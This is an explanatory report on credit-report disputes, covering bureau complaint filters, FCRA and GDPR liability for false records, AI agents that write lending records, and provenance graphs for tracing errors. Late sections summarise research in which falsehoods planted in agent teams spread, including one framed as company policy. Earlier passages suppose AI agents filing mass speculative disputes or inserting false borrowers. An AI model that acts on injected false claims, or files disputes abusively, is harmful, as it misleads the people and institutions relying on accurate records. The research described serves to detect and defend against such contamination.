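ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax had no similar decline. The CFPB reports that the three bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024.

Both accounts can be true, because ProPublica compares each company's rate, while the CFPB adds up complaints. Suppose each bureau receives 800,000 complaints in one year and 1.7 million in the next. Bureau A's rates below are roughly Experian's, and the other rates are invented.

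| | Relief in year 1 | Relief in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau A | 20% (160,000) | 1% (17,000) |
| Bureau B | 70% (560,000) | 55% (935,000) |
| Bureau C | 70% (560,000) | 70% (1,190,000) |
| All three | 53% (1.28 million) | 42% (2.14 million) |

Total relief rises by two-thirds although no bureau has become more generous and two have become less so.

The real combined rate probably fell too. The 2.1 million closures with relief in 2025 equalled about 41% of the 5.1 million complaints about the bureaus. The 1.3 million such closures in 2024 equalled about 41% of complaints on all subjects, so the rate for complaints about the bureaus alone must have been higher that year.

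The CFPB also says that companies used different definitions of relief, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. Given the Equifax example from 2022, Experian may still have been correcting reports after it stopped reporting relief. Experian did not answer ProPublica's specific questions about the decline. TransUnion said it now moves third-party complaints with too little documentation to an internal channel, where the public would not see any relief.

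The CFPB's public database leaves out complaints that companies return because they suspect the consumer of fraud, so outsiders can't check whether the suspicions were justified. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints for this reason in 2025, and one bureau, which the CFPB does not name, made more than 90% of those returns.

ProPublica links the falls at Experian and TransUnion to the Trump administration's cuts at the CFPB. Equifax's record fits that explanation, since the company had agreed to a binding order days before the administration took office. But one company is weak evidence, and the order did not specifically mention complaints to the CFPB.

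The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) describes how Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month through an almost entirely automated process. In the vast majority of cases, it accepted the furnisher's answer without review. It rejected some reliable documents because they showed only part of an account number. In some letters, it told consumers that it had both verified and deleted the same item. Equifax neither admitted nor denied these findings. It paid $15 million and agreed, among other changes, to stop dismissing repeat disputes automatically.

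### Disputes that leave no reliable trace

Equifax had trouble with repeat disputes partly because it kept poor records of earlier ones. According to the order, staff had to reconstruct what had happened from information in several systems. If someone disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days, Equifax presumed the later disputes were frivolous unless they contained new information. It had no effective way to tell whether the person was being a nuisance or its own first investigation had failed.

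The other bureaus' records may be no better. In December 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that about 90% of complainants said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the credit bureau. Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Experian confirmed earlier disputes at least as often as consumers claimed them, and slightly more often in most months since 2024.

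TransUnion's figure jumped from about 5% to 30% in 2022, while consumers' answers stayed near 90%. Some consumers may be counting a phone call, or saying yes because they think the form requires it, but that can't explain the jump. The CFPB concluded in 2023 that inaccurate answers from the bureaus might be the likelier cause of such swings.

Institutions pass disputes themselves around and disagree about them, so each dispute needs a shared record. When Ana disputes the loan, she and the bureau should both hold a receipt that lists the date, the item, her reasons and the documents she sent. The bureau should add whom it asked, what they checked and how the dispute ended. Ana could then prove to the CFPB that she had already disputed the loan. The lender could see that her second letter concerned a question it had never properly answered, and the bureau could recognise five letters about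 one loan as a single unresolved problem.

### Half a minute for each item

ProPublica notes that TransUnion had 171 people responding to disputes in 2021, when consumers disputed about 38 million items. If each of them worked 2,000 hours that year and did nothing else, the time available per item was

(171 × 2,000 × 3,600 seconds) ÷ 37.9 million ≈ 32 seconds.

This figure does not measure the time TransUnion's staff spent on the items they examined. Software handled many items without them, which would have left more time for the rest, but the 171 staff may also have had other duties. Headcount is only a rough guide to staff time. Equifax's headcount, for example, fell from 1,300 to 1,040 between 2019 and 2021, while its estimated staff hours on disputes rose by 16%.

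The hours that the other two bureaus reported are a better check. Dividing them by the number of items disputed in 2021 gives about 21 seconds per item at Experian and 69 at Equifax. The two companies received similar numbers of items, so the threefold gap suggests that they automated to different degrees.

Experian also told the subcommittee that its staff spent about seven minutes on the average dispute. If staff handled every dispute, the average one would need to cover about 20 items to match the figure of 21 seconds per item. Equifax's disputes averaged fewer than three items. If Experian's were similar, its staff could have handled only about one in eight disputes, with software handling the rest.

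A program can confirm that a lender reported a payment, or delete an entry after the furnisher misses its deadline, so not every item needs seven minutes of a person's time. But few people at these bureaus had time to read a contract or notice that a furnisher's answer contradicted a consumer's letter. In 2021, the bureaus sent 54% to 80% of disputes on to furnishers, so any real examination of the evidence usually had to happen there.

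### Where the flood comes from

The bureaus blame much of the growth on credit repair companies. The CFPB agrees that some of these companies misuse its complaint system. It also points to social media personalities who urge followers to complain, people who complain more than once, and AI tools that act for consumers. It has not published an estimate of how much each contributes.

Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before chatbots such as ChatGPT were available to the public, so AI cannot have started the growth. But AI may well have contributed when complaints doubled in 2024 and again in 2025. In January 2023 the CFPB published a sample dispute letter written by ChatGPT and warned that such letters might trigger the bureaus' filters, even when a real consumer had asked for them.

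AI agents make disputes almost free to file, but investigating one properly still takes someone's time. A credit repair company could have agents dispute every negative entry in thousands of files each month, hoping that some furnishers will fail to reply and the bureau will have to delete true information. The same technology would also help people with real errors, many of whom never look at their files. Ana's agent could find Daniel's loan the day it appeared and write to the bureau, the lender and the landlord within a minute. More AI-filed disputes could therefore mean more abuse, more corrections or both, and nobody could tell which from the total alone.

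### Who disputes, and what follows

Any barrier to disputes will affect some groups more than others. *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports* (Sandler, 2021) uses a CFPB sample of about five million credit records from one bureau. Sandler looked for dispute flags, which lenders attach to contested accounts, on loans and cards opened from 2012 to 2019.

People with flagged accounts were generally younger and had lower credit scores. Those with flagged car loans, student loans or store cards were about twice as likely as other borrowers to have had a score below 620 before opening the account. In neighbourhoods where most residents were Black, 2.8% of car loans were flagged at some point, compared with 0.8% where most residents were white. The gap shrank but did not disappear when Sandler took account of age, credit score and neighbourhood income.

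These groups may have more errors in their files, or they may find more of the errors that are there. Lenders refuse people with low scores more often, and the refusal notices may prompt those people to check their files. The data can't separate the two explanations.

The accounts had been in people's files for more than two years on average before a flag appeared. Credit scores then rose by an average of 3 to 13 points, depending on the type of credit. Some changes were much larger, with about a tenth of disputers gaining more than 40 points and another tenth losing 30 or more. Scores also move for other reasons, so the disputes may not have caused these changes.

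About 13% of flagged student loans disappeared from the file by the next quarter, and about 40% within four years. Many unflagged student loans also disappeared, often because a new servicer or a consolidation made them look like new loans, and flagged loans were only about 30% more likely to disappear than unflagged ones. More than 40% of flagged car loans closed within four years with the flag still attached, some because the borrower had finished paying. The quarterly snapshots miss any dispute that a lender settled quickly, so Sandler's results describe the slower cases best.

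### What each barrier would block

A filter can be right about most of the disputes it stops and still do serious harm. Suppose a bureau receives 1,000 disputes, 200 of them valid, and its filter stops 640 of the invalid ones and 50 of the valid ones. About 93% of the disputes it stops are invalid, but a quarter of the people with valid disputes never get an investigation.

The bureaus' filters relied heavily on appearance. Experian told the House subcommittee that it compared ink colour, fonts and wording, and TransUnion's guide for staff mentioned envelopes of the same size, colour and type. Such rules can identify a company that posts thousands of identical letters, but they also catch people who copy the sample letters that the CFPB and the FTC publish. AI will make wording a less reliable sign of abuse, since honest consumers may get similar letters from the same chatbot while an abuser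 can ask for a thousand different versions.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was able to test the credit bureaus' filters for CFPB complaints when the bureaus relaxed them in 2022. It compared complaints that had passed the strict filters with complaints answered after the change, including only those handled by staff who had worked in both periods. The bureaus reported relief in 14% of the first group and more than 56% of the second. If the filters had mainly removed baseless complaints, the first group should have had the higher rate. Nearly 24,000 people whom the bureaus had previously screened out later obtained relief, though some may have complained about something new.

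This is good evidence that the filters blocked valid complaints, but the gap probably overstates how many. At TransUnion, reported relief rose from just under 19% to just under 80%. For the filters alone to explain that, the complaints they blocked must have been several times more likely to succeed than those they let through. More plausibly, the bureaus also became more willing to grant relief, or to report it, while the CFPB was watching them closely.

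The CFPB now requires people who create an online account to verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and it plans to validate postal addresses. This should stop some impostors and some mass-produced accounts. It will be hardest on people without their own phone or a stable address, and on those who need a relative to complain for them. A bureau's own identity check can also lock out people with mixed files. Identity checks can't screen out disputes that lack merit, because a real person can authorise an agent to dispute a debt they owe.

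**Exhaustion rules.** Since early 2026 the CFPB has told consumers to dispute errors with the bureau before they complain, and it may let bureaus return complaints from people who have not. This order has a sound legal basis, because the FCRA makes the bureau's investigation the ordinary remedy, but it is hard to prove that a dispute took place. Of every 100 complainants, about 90 say they have already tried, yet Equifax would confirm only 37. If bureaus could rely on their own records, Equifax could turn away at least 53 people who say they have followed the rule, and TransUnion at least 60. With a shared receipt, the same rule would only make an honest complainant wait for the bureau to investigate.

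A filing fee would discourage agents from filing thousands of speculative disputes, but the FCRA makes disputes free, so Congress would have to change the law. A fee would also discourage people with small errors or little money, and Sandler's figures suggest that many disputers have trouble getting credit. Credit repair companies already charge their customers and could pass the fee on to them. A deposit refunded to successful disputers would be fairer only if the bureau reached the right answer. In the earlier example of 40 people with false records, 25 would lose both the dispute and the deposit if lenders checked only their own files.

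**Triage.** A bureau can instead use the same clues to decide which disputes to examine first and how closely. It could give priority to someone about to lose a home, and combine repeated disputes about the same item into one investigation. It could also look for furnishers with unusually many disputes. If an AI agent at one lender has added false joint borrowers to 500 loans, 500 similar letters may be the first sign of the fault, but a filter that treats similar wording as abuse would discard them. The Equifax order found that the company had no process for considering a furnisher's wider problems when it handled individual disputes.

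Triage doesn't block valid disputes, but it can rank them so low that they miss the 30-day legal deadline. Bureaus therefore need to know what they are ranking low. Clyburn suggested that the CFPB audit a random sample of discarded disputes, and the same method would work for any filter or ranking. TransUnion discarded about 4.7 million disputes in 2021. If investigators had examined 1,000 of them at random and found 50 valid, they could have estimated that roughly 230,000 of the discarded disputes were valid.

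## Who is liable for a false record

If Ana's lender removes Daniel's loan from her file after she disputes it, the lender will probably owe her nothing, even though she has already lost an apartment because of the error. The FCRA gives furnishers and bureaus several duties but lets individuals sue over only some of them. Ana's chance of compensation depends on which duty the lender or bureau broke, and when.

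### Which duties individuals can enforce

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1681s–2*, a furnisher may not report information that it "knows or has reasonable cause to believe" is inaccurate. Reasonable cause requires specific knowledge, beyond the consumer's allegations, that would make a reasonable person seriously doubt the record. If the furnisher finds that something it reported is wrong, it must promptly correct the record with the bureau and stop reporting the error.

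A furnisher is exempt from the rule about what it knows if it clearly gives consumers an address for reporting errors. It then breaks the basic ban only if a consumer has written to that address about a specific error and the information is wrong. It must still correct any errors it finds itself.

Only federal agencies and state officials can enforce these duties or the duty to investigate a dispute that a consumer sends directly to the furnisher. If Ana writes only to her lender, and the lender ignores her for a year, she can't sue it under the FCRA.

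She gains that right once she disputes the loan with the bureau and the bureau notifies the lender. If the lender then fails to investigate properly, she can sue. Oleksandr Panchenko did this in *Panchenko v. Comenity Capital Bank*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. When he moved to the United States from Ukraine in 2023, he found credit card debts in his name that he blamed on an identity thief. He sued the bank after his disputes failed.

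The bar on private suits protects furnishers but not bureaus. Ana could sue the bureau for failing to follow reasonable procedures even if she hadn't disputed the loan first, but a false entry doesn't prove that the procedures were unreasonable. An established lender reported the loan with Ana's correct details, so the bureau could argue that it had no reason to doubt the entry until she wrote.

The bureau's position is weaker once a consumer has disputed a record. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose report showed a growing card balance even after the card company had refunded the late fees and interest. An Illinois federal court refused to dismiss her claim that the three bureaus had not reasonably investigated her dispute.

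| Duty | Who owes it | Can an individual sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Report accurately and correct known errors | Furnisher | No |
| Investigate a dispute sent directly by the consumer | Furnisher | No |
| Investigate a dispute forwarded by a bureau | Furnisher | Yes |
| Follow reasonable procedures for accuracy | Bureau | Yes, without disputing first |
| Reinvestigate a disputed record | Bureau | Yes |

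### What a successful claimant can recover

A company that negligently breaks one of the enforceable duties must pay the consumer's actual losses and legal costs. For a wilful breach, which includes a reckless one, the consumer can choose damages of $100 to $1,000 without proving a loss, and the court can add punitive damages. Albanese (2021), a lawyer who represents consumers, explains in *Big Data & Big Errors* that Congress added the fixed amounts in 1996 because people had struggled to prove what inaccurate reports cost them. Fixed amounts also made class actions easier because courts no longer had to calculate each person's loss.

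The Supreme Court narrowed these claims in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion sold lenders an alert for customers whose names matched a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names. A car dealer saw the alert for Sergio Ramirez and refused to sell him a car. A jury awarded more than $60 million to a class of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files.

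The Court held that federal courts can award damages only to people who have suffered a concrete harm. The 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses met that test, but the other 6,332 did not, because their false alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files during the period the case covered. Ana should meet it too, since a landlord and an insurer have acted on the loan. If she had found the loan before anyone else did, she would probably have had no federal claim for the inaccuracy.

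State courts may be more open to FCRA claims. The law firm Littler reports that California's appeals courts disagree about whether the person suing must have suffered a concrete injury.

### The free first error

In *Big Data & Big Errors*, written for the advocacy group Student Borrower Protection Center, Albanese argues that the law gives furnishers a "free pass". A consumer generally can't sue a furnisher that fixes an error within 30 days of a dispute, however much damage the error had already done.

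His main example is Great Lakes, a student loan servicer. In March 2020 Congress suspended payments on federal student loans and required servicers to report the suspended payments as if borrowers had made them. In May, Great Lakes instead told the credit bureaus that millions of borrowers had postponed their payments. Albanese says as many as five million people saw their credit scores drop.

The case for making furnishers pay for first errors is that they can check their records more cheaply than anyone else, that the people whose information they misreport otherwise bear the loss, and that liability would therefore make records more accurate. Each claim is partly right.

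### Who can check most cheaply

Ana's lender holds the signed contract and could have checked the new joint-borrower field against it before sending its May batch. The bureau would have had to ask the lender for the contract. The hallucination snowball experiment also supports checking early, because the gate nearest the source caught almost every error that any gate caught.

A source can also correct many records at once. If five million Great Lakes borrowers had each spent half an hour disputing an error, they would have spent 2.5 million hours on something the servicer could correct in one update.

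But sometimes another party is better placed. When a bureau puts a father's debt in his son's file, the lender has reported the truth, and only the bureau can fix its matching. A company that bought a debt may never have received the contract. In coerced debt, where an abusive partner forces someone to borrow, the contract may look valid.

Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi (2026), in *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update*, describe a 2024 CFPB consultation on whether to treat coerced debt as identity theft, which would let victims have the debt blocked from their files. Consumer groups generally supported the change. The credit reporting industry said the CFPB lacked the authority to make it and that it would increase abuse by credit repair companies. A lender can't detect coercion by rechecking a signature. The argument that a source should be liable because it can easily check its records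 therefore supports liability for errors that its own evidence would have revealed, but not for every false record it sends.

### Who bears the loss

The landlord refused Ana on 9 June, and her dispute reached the bureau on 22 June. Suppose the lender then confirms the loan without opening the contract. Ana can sue over that investigation, but the lender can reply that even a perfect one would have come too late to save the apartment. She has a better claim for later losses, such as another bank refusing her a loan in August. If the bureau also shows that it had no reason to doubt the lender before 22 June, Ana bears the loss of the apartment herself.

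The landlord loses too, having turned away a good tenant, and lenders that read false records may turn away good customers. They will rarely find out, and the furnisher that made the error bears only a small part of these losses.

Liability would shift some of the loss to the source, but Ana would still have to prove that the loan caused the refusal, and the landlord's notice doesn't have to give the reasons. The total size of such losses is also hard to estimate, because the FTC's accuracy study did not observe what lenders charged people whose records had errors.

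### Whether liability makes records more accurate

Suppose a lender reports 100,000 loans, 1,000 of them falsely, and each false record costs the person it describes an average of $500. The lender could check every contract for $1 a loan and prevent 800 of the errors. It would spend $100,000 to prevent $400,000 of harm.

If the lender owes nothing for errors it corrects after a dispute, it saves money by not checking. If it had to compensate everyone, checking would save it $300,000, because it would pay $100,000 for the checks and $100,000 for the remaining errors instead of $500,000 in compensation.

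That assumes everyone claims. If only a share *c* of the people affected do so, the checks save the lender money only when

*c* × 800 × $500 > $100,000, or *c* > 25%.

If one person in ten files a claim, the lender will still skip the checks. Many people never read their credit reports, so the real share could easily be that low. Awarding $1,000 per claim would lower the threshold to 12.5%, and a class action could include people who never knew about the error.

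Albanese says current law makes class actions against furnishers difficult. A furnisher can argue that only people who disputed through a bureau may join, and that the court must examine each investigation separately. Some courts have held that individuals can't get an order making a company change its practices. Albanese proposes letting one person file a dispute for everyone with the same error, and requiring the furnisher to look for the cause.

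Past lawsuits have had mixed effects. In *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), an appeals court upheld an award of about $150,000 over the same kind of terrorist alert that later appeared in Ramirez's report, but TransUnion was still matching on names alone in 2011. A card company lost *Johnson v. MBNA* because it had checked only its computer system. Eight years later, furnishers' employees were typically still doing the same.

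Larger suits seem to have done more. Albanese credits class actions with changing how the bureaus report debts after bankruptcy and with persuading them to stop reporting civil judgments and tax liens (government claims on the property of people who owe tax).

Dropping whole categories of records removed true entries along with false ones, which is a serious objection to liability. If checking an old debt costs $20 and the lender gains only $5 by keeping it on file, the lender will delete it even if the borrower owes the money. The error rate would fall, but other lenders would know less about who repays. Furnishers can already avoid investigating disputed records by deleting them, and liability for first errors would give them a reason to delete undisputed records too.

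Lenders might also stop reporting altogether, since furnishing is voluntary. California's experience is partial evidence on this. In 1996 Congress overrode most state laws on furnishers' responsibilities, but it spared a California law against reporting information that a furnisher knows or should know is wrong. In *Gorman v. Wolpoff & Abramson* (2009), a federal appeals court let consumers sue under that law. Lenders still report on Californians, so this kind of liability has not driven them away in large numbers. Some small furnishers may have stopped, however, and it is unclear whether Californian files became more accurate. Researchers could investigate both questions by comparing files in California and neighbouring states before and after the ruling.

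Finally, credit repair companies could threaten to sue unless a lender deletes an accurate record of a debt. The claimant would have to prove that the record was false, but even a weak case costs money to defend, so some lenders would delete the record instead. Congress anticipated similar abuse of direct disputes, and lets furnishers disregard those that a credit repair company submits or prepares.

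Congress could reduce these risks by making a source liable only for first errors that its own evidence would have revealed. A lender that had checked the contract before reporting would have a defence, so it would have less reason to delete true debts. The argument for this rule is mainly about incentives, because the lawsuits above don't measure how liability affects error rates.

### Honda and Acima

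For now, the main legal risk furnishers face over first errors is enforcement by public authorities. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered American Honda Finance, the carmaker's lending arm, to pay $10.3 million to consumers and a $2.5 million penalty. Kuehn and colleagues explain that Honda had let customers postpone payments during the pandemic and promised to report their accounts as current, then reported those who didn't pay as delinquent. The CFPB also found that Honda had failed to correct information it knew was wrong. The order requires the company to check for errors monthly and use disputes to find their underlying causes.

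The CFPB sued Acima, a lease-to-own finance company, in July 2024, alleging that it had supplied inaccurate data on millions of consumers, some of it knowingly. Acima replied that the CFPB had no authority over lease-to-own transactions and that the agency's funding was unconstitutional. In March 2025, under the new administration, the CFPB dropped the case permanently, before a court had ruled on Acima's motion to dismiss.

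The two cases differ in more than timing, because Honda had agreed to an order while Acima was contesting the CFPB's authority. But Kuehn and colleagues report that the CFPB dropped several enforcement cases after the change in leadership, and a furnisher deciding how much to spend on accuracy can't predict how a future administration will treat it.

Procedural mistakes can also defeat a public case. The CFPB nearly lost part of its suit against Experian because an agreement to extend the filing deadline left out the company it was suing. Orrick's *District court allows CFPB’s amended FCRA claims to proceed against credit reporting* (2025) reports that the court let those claims continue after the CFPB alleged that both sides had made a mistake.

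State officials can also enforce furnishers' duties, but Albanese notes that for some violations they can seek damages only after a furnisher has disobeyed a court order.

### When an AI agent writes the record

The FCRA places these duties on a "person" who furnishes information, a term that includes a company but not its software. Ana's lender is therefore responsible for reporting the loan, even though an AI agent filled in the field. Daniel and the agent's developer contributed to the error, but neither reported anything to the bureau, so the furnisher duties don't apply to them.

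What the lender "knows" is less clear. The contract is in its archive, but the agent never opened it, and no employee noticed the conflict. Courts often treat what employees learn at work as the company's knowledge, but it's uncertain whether they would treat an AI agent's log the same way. If they did, a lender whose agent read the contract and recorded a doubt could be worse off than one whose agent never looked. A duty to check before reporting would remove that reason to avoid looking.

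Who can best prevent an error also depends on what caused it. Ana's lender could have checked her contract, but if the same agent adds false borrowers at eight lenders, the developer can fix the fault for all of them. The developer may have little financial reason to do so. *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide for employers from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, warns about contracts that limit a vendor's liability to its subscription fees. Under such a contract, Ana's lender would bear most of the cost of a fault that only the vendor could repair.

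The shared database where landlords pool summaries of applicants might qualify as a "consumer reporting agency", the FCRA's term for credit bureaus and similar hubs. The definition covers anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers in order to supply reports to others, whether for fees, for dues or as a nonprofit cooperative. If the database qualified, Ana could see and dispute the entry "ignores creditor", and could sue the operator for unreasonable procedures without disputing the entry first.

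The law exempts a company's report about its own dealings with a consumer. This exemption probably covers much of what the lender tells the landlord directly, but it fits the landlord's summary poorly because the summary mostly repeats what the lender's agent said.

### Whether an AI scoring vendor is a reporting agency

In November 2024 the CFPB issued guidance, Circular 2024-06, on background dossiers and algorithmic scores for employers. Kuehn and colleagues explain that the CFPB generally regarded these products as consumer reports when a third party assembled or evaluated the information for employment decisions, whatever method it used. The CFPB also disagreed with earlier FTC staff advice that selling software for compiling reports did not make a company a reporting agency.

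The next month, a proposed rule on data brokers went further. It would have treated anyone who "contributes or alters the content" of consumer information as assembling or evaluating it. A company might then have become a reporting agency if its agents regularly reworded such information for other firms, as the landlord's agent did when it turned "has not responded" into "ignores creditor". The proposal would also have covered information that a recipient used to decide on credit or employment, even if the supplier had not expected that use. The CFPB withdrew both documents in May 2025, which didn't change the statute but left the question to the courts.

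Courts had already taken a narrower view. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), Fannie Mae's underwriting software had wrongly reported to lenders that a couple had been through a foreclosure. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Fannie Mae was not a reporting agency, partly because it had only supplied the tool that lenders used to assemble the information. In *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2015), a California federal court dismissed FCRA claims over a LinkedIn feature that helped employers find people who had worked with an applicant.

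The lawsuit over Eightfold's hiring software is now testing these limits. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, two job applicants allege that the company combines applications and employers' own data with data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and scores each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. They say employers often look only at people with high scores.

Eightfold says it supplies software that employers use internally, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In a July brief summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), the company denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* supports that position by comparing Eightfold with a database company, which doesn't become a reporting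 agency just because its customers store personal data in its software.

The comparison is good if an employer supplies all the information and the software only ranks it. It is much weaker if Eightfold adds facts from elsewhere, because the employer then receives information it did not have. The CFPB's withdrawn circular made a similar distinction. The same test could apply to lending agents, where a vendor looks like a toolmaker if its agent reads only one lender's files, and more like a bureau if its agents carry notes between lenders.

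On 4 August 2026, a federal judge heard arguments on Eightfold's motion to dismiss. She had not yet ruled about a month later, according to Epstein Becker Green. The National Law Review notes that the damages of $100 to $1,000 for wilful violations apply to each violation. One wilful violation against each of a million applicants would therefore mean damages of $100 million to $1 billion.

Eightfold's defence could expose it to liability under other laws. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case about another company's hiring software, the court has let applicants argue that the vendor acted as the employers' agent. That argument may become easier to make the more closely a vendor ties its work to an employer's hiring process. But a discrimination claim would not give applicants a general right to correct false records about them.

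### How EU law assigns liability

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, whether or not it is a credit bureau. If Ana lived in the EU, her lender, the bureau and the landlord would each normally be the controller of their own records about her and would have to take every reasonable step to keep those records accurate.

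She could seek compensation from any controller whose breach of the GDPR had harmed her, without first filing a dispute through a bureau. She would have to prove the breach and the harm, which can include distress. The controller could avoid liability by proving it was not responsible for what caused the harm. If several organisations were responsible for harm from the same processing, she could recover the full amount from one, which could then seek contributions from the others.

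A lender in the EU is therefore not automatically excused for a first error. But a false record alone doesn't prove a breach, since a lender may have taken reasonable steps and still made a mistake. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2023 that compensation requires actual damage as well as a breach. That resembles the limit in *Ramirez*, but the EU court set no minimum level of seriousness for the harm.

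An AI vendor that handles data only on a lender's instructions is usually a "processor", with narrower duties and liability than a "controller". If it uses the data for its own purposes, such as building a shared database about borrowers, it becomes a controller. A scoring company can also be responsible for decisions its customers formally make. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, makes an automated decision itself when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily.

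New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so Ana could not use them to recover the extra cost of her apartment. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Many errors probably remain even where people have a right to compensation. Britain's data protection rules are much like the EU's, and many people in the Which? survey reported mistakes in their credit files, although nobody confirmed these reports.

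## What a record must carry to be traceable

Ana's entry in the landlords' shared database reads "undisclosed delinquent loan, ignores creditor". Another landlord's agent can read this and refuse her, but it can't tell which creditor the entry refers to, whether anyone checked a contract, or that Ana has since disputed the loan. It also can't tell that the information came from the lender, which anyone would need to know to hold the lender liable.

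What the entry lacks is its provenance, which consists of the answers to six questions:

| Question | Answer for the landlord's summary |
|---|---|
| Who asserted this? | The landlord's screening agent, relying on the lender's servicing agent |
| On what evidence? | Daniel's chat message and an old joint loan; nobody opened the new loan's contract |
| From which earlier records? | The bureau's entry and the servicing agent's note |
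| When? | 9 June, from a claim that dates from early May |
| With what standing? | Asserted; Ana has disputed the underlying loan since 22 June |
| Who received it? | Any landlord whose agent has looked her up |

A record's standing is "asserted" until someone disputes it, and "superseded" once a correction replaces it. The standing can change after the agent writes the summary, so someone has to keep it up to date.

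### Explanations, logs and signatures

An explanation gives the reasons for a decision, but it wouldn't tell Ana how the loan got into her file.

A log lists events in order. The lender's log might show that its agent read Daniel's message, opened the old joint loan and then updated the new account, but not whether the update relied on the message. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, defines provenance as a set of labelled links between records and events, and one event following another doesn't count as a link.

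A log can look normal when the result is wrong. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) corrupted the data that teams of AI agents had extracted from files, then compared each run with a clean one. In 15.3% of 614 comparisons, the team reached a wrong answer by much the same steps as in the clean run. An auditor looking for unusual activity would probably have missed those errors.

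A digital signature shows who sent a record and that nobody has altered it since. If the lender had signed its May batch, the signature would be valid even though the claim about Ana's loan was false. Lessard, Blackburn and colleagues (2026), in *Distance from the Truth*, concede that a signature can't make an inaccurate input accurate, although their company, ChainIT, sells a system for tying evidence to its source. The signature would still help Ana, because the lender couldn't later deny sending the claim.

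### Ana's loan as a graph

*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards body W3C, is a general model for describing provenance. It has three basic parts. An entity is a thing such as a message or a database entry. An activity is a process that uses entities or generates new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software responsible for an activity. The model also has a derivation link, which shows that one entity came from another. For example, wasDerivedFrom(bureau_entry, borrower_field) means that the bureau's entry came from the lender's joint-borrower field.

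Ana's case looks like this:

| New entity | Activity | Agent | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-borrower field | Account update, early May | Servicing agent, for the lender | Daniel's message; old joint loan |
| Servicing note | Account update, early May | Servicing agent, for the lender | Daniel's message; joint-borrower field |
| Bureau entry | Loading the lender's May batch | Credit bureau | Joint-borrower field |
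| Landlord's summary | Screening, 9 June | Screening agent, for the landlord | Bureau entry; servicing note |
| Refusal | Screening, 9 June | Screening agent, for the landlord | Landlord's summary |
| Higher price band | Renewal, 11 June | Insurer's agent, for the insurer | Bureau entry |

The contract for the new loan, which only Daniel signed, is missing from the last column because no agent opened it.

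Following the links backwards leads to the source. The insurer's price band came from the bureau's entry, which came from the joint-borrower field. The landlord's refusal came from the summary, which drew on the bureau's entry and the servicing note, both of which came from the same field. An agent with this graph could see that the entry and the note were not independent evidence against Ana.

Following the links forwards from the joint-borrower field leads to the affected records: the note, the bureau's entry, the summary, the refusal and the price band. A search that only went forwards from the bureau's entry, where Ana first saw the loan, would miss the note, because the note didn't come from the bureau. The search therefore has to go back to the source first.

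A forward search can also list decisions that drew on the false field but would have been the same without it. If Ana's insurer would have raised her premium anyway, the price band would still be on the list. The search can also miss uses of the false field if the graph contains only derivation links. A second landlord's agent might read the summary, turn Ana away and write nothing down. For the search to find this use, the database has to record each reading as an activity that used the summary.

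A record can be derived from a source that doesn't support it. The joint-borrower field came from Daniel's message that Ana always handled the car payments, but paying a bill doesn't make someone a borrower. To record this difference, Wang and colleagues' survey adds separate links for "supports" and "contradicts", which PROV lacks. It also changes the meaning of "invalidation", which in PROV marks the end of an entity's existence. Ana's record still exists, and she needs a way to mark it as one that nobody should rely on.

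### Tracing claims between agents

Xie and colleagues, who measured how falsehoods spread through agent teams, also built a tool that draws such a graph while the agents work. The tool intercepts each message and splits it into single claims. For each claim, it stores the source, the time and links to the claims that support or contradict it. It also separates confirmed claims from unverified ones.

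The tool passes on a new claim if it follows from a confirmed claim, and sends the message back for rewriting if it contradicts one. The tool treats any other claim as uncertain and, depending on the setting, either forwards it with a warning or checks it against outside evidence.

In tests on three toolkits with planted falsehoods, 32% of runs ended with a usable product free of the falsehood when agents simply reviewed their own messages. With the tool, 88% did in its lightest setting and 93% in its strictest. The strictest setting processed about four and a half times as much text per successful run as self-review, and took 218 seconds instead of 92. In one toolkit, the lightest setting succeeded in only 58% of runs when the falsehood was presented as company policy.

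These figures are for the whole tool, including its access to a purpose-built store of reference facts. Tracing and checking claims barely helped when Xie and colleagues stopped the tool from blocking messages. Only 3.1% of those runs avoided the falsehood, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The tool can also replay old logs to find where a false claim entered, but the tests covered only live use.

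The design depends heavily on which claims count as confirmed. If the lender's false field entered the graph as confirmed, Ana's statement that she never signed would contradict it, and the tool would send her statement back as an error.

### Finding the agent that made the mistake

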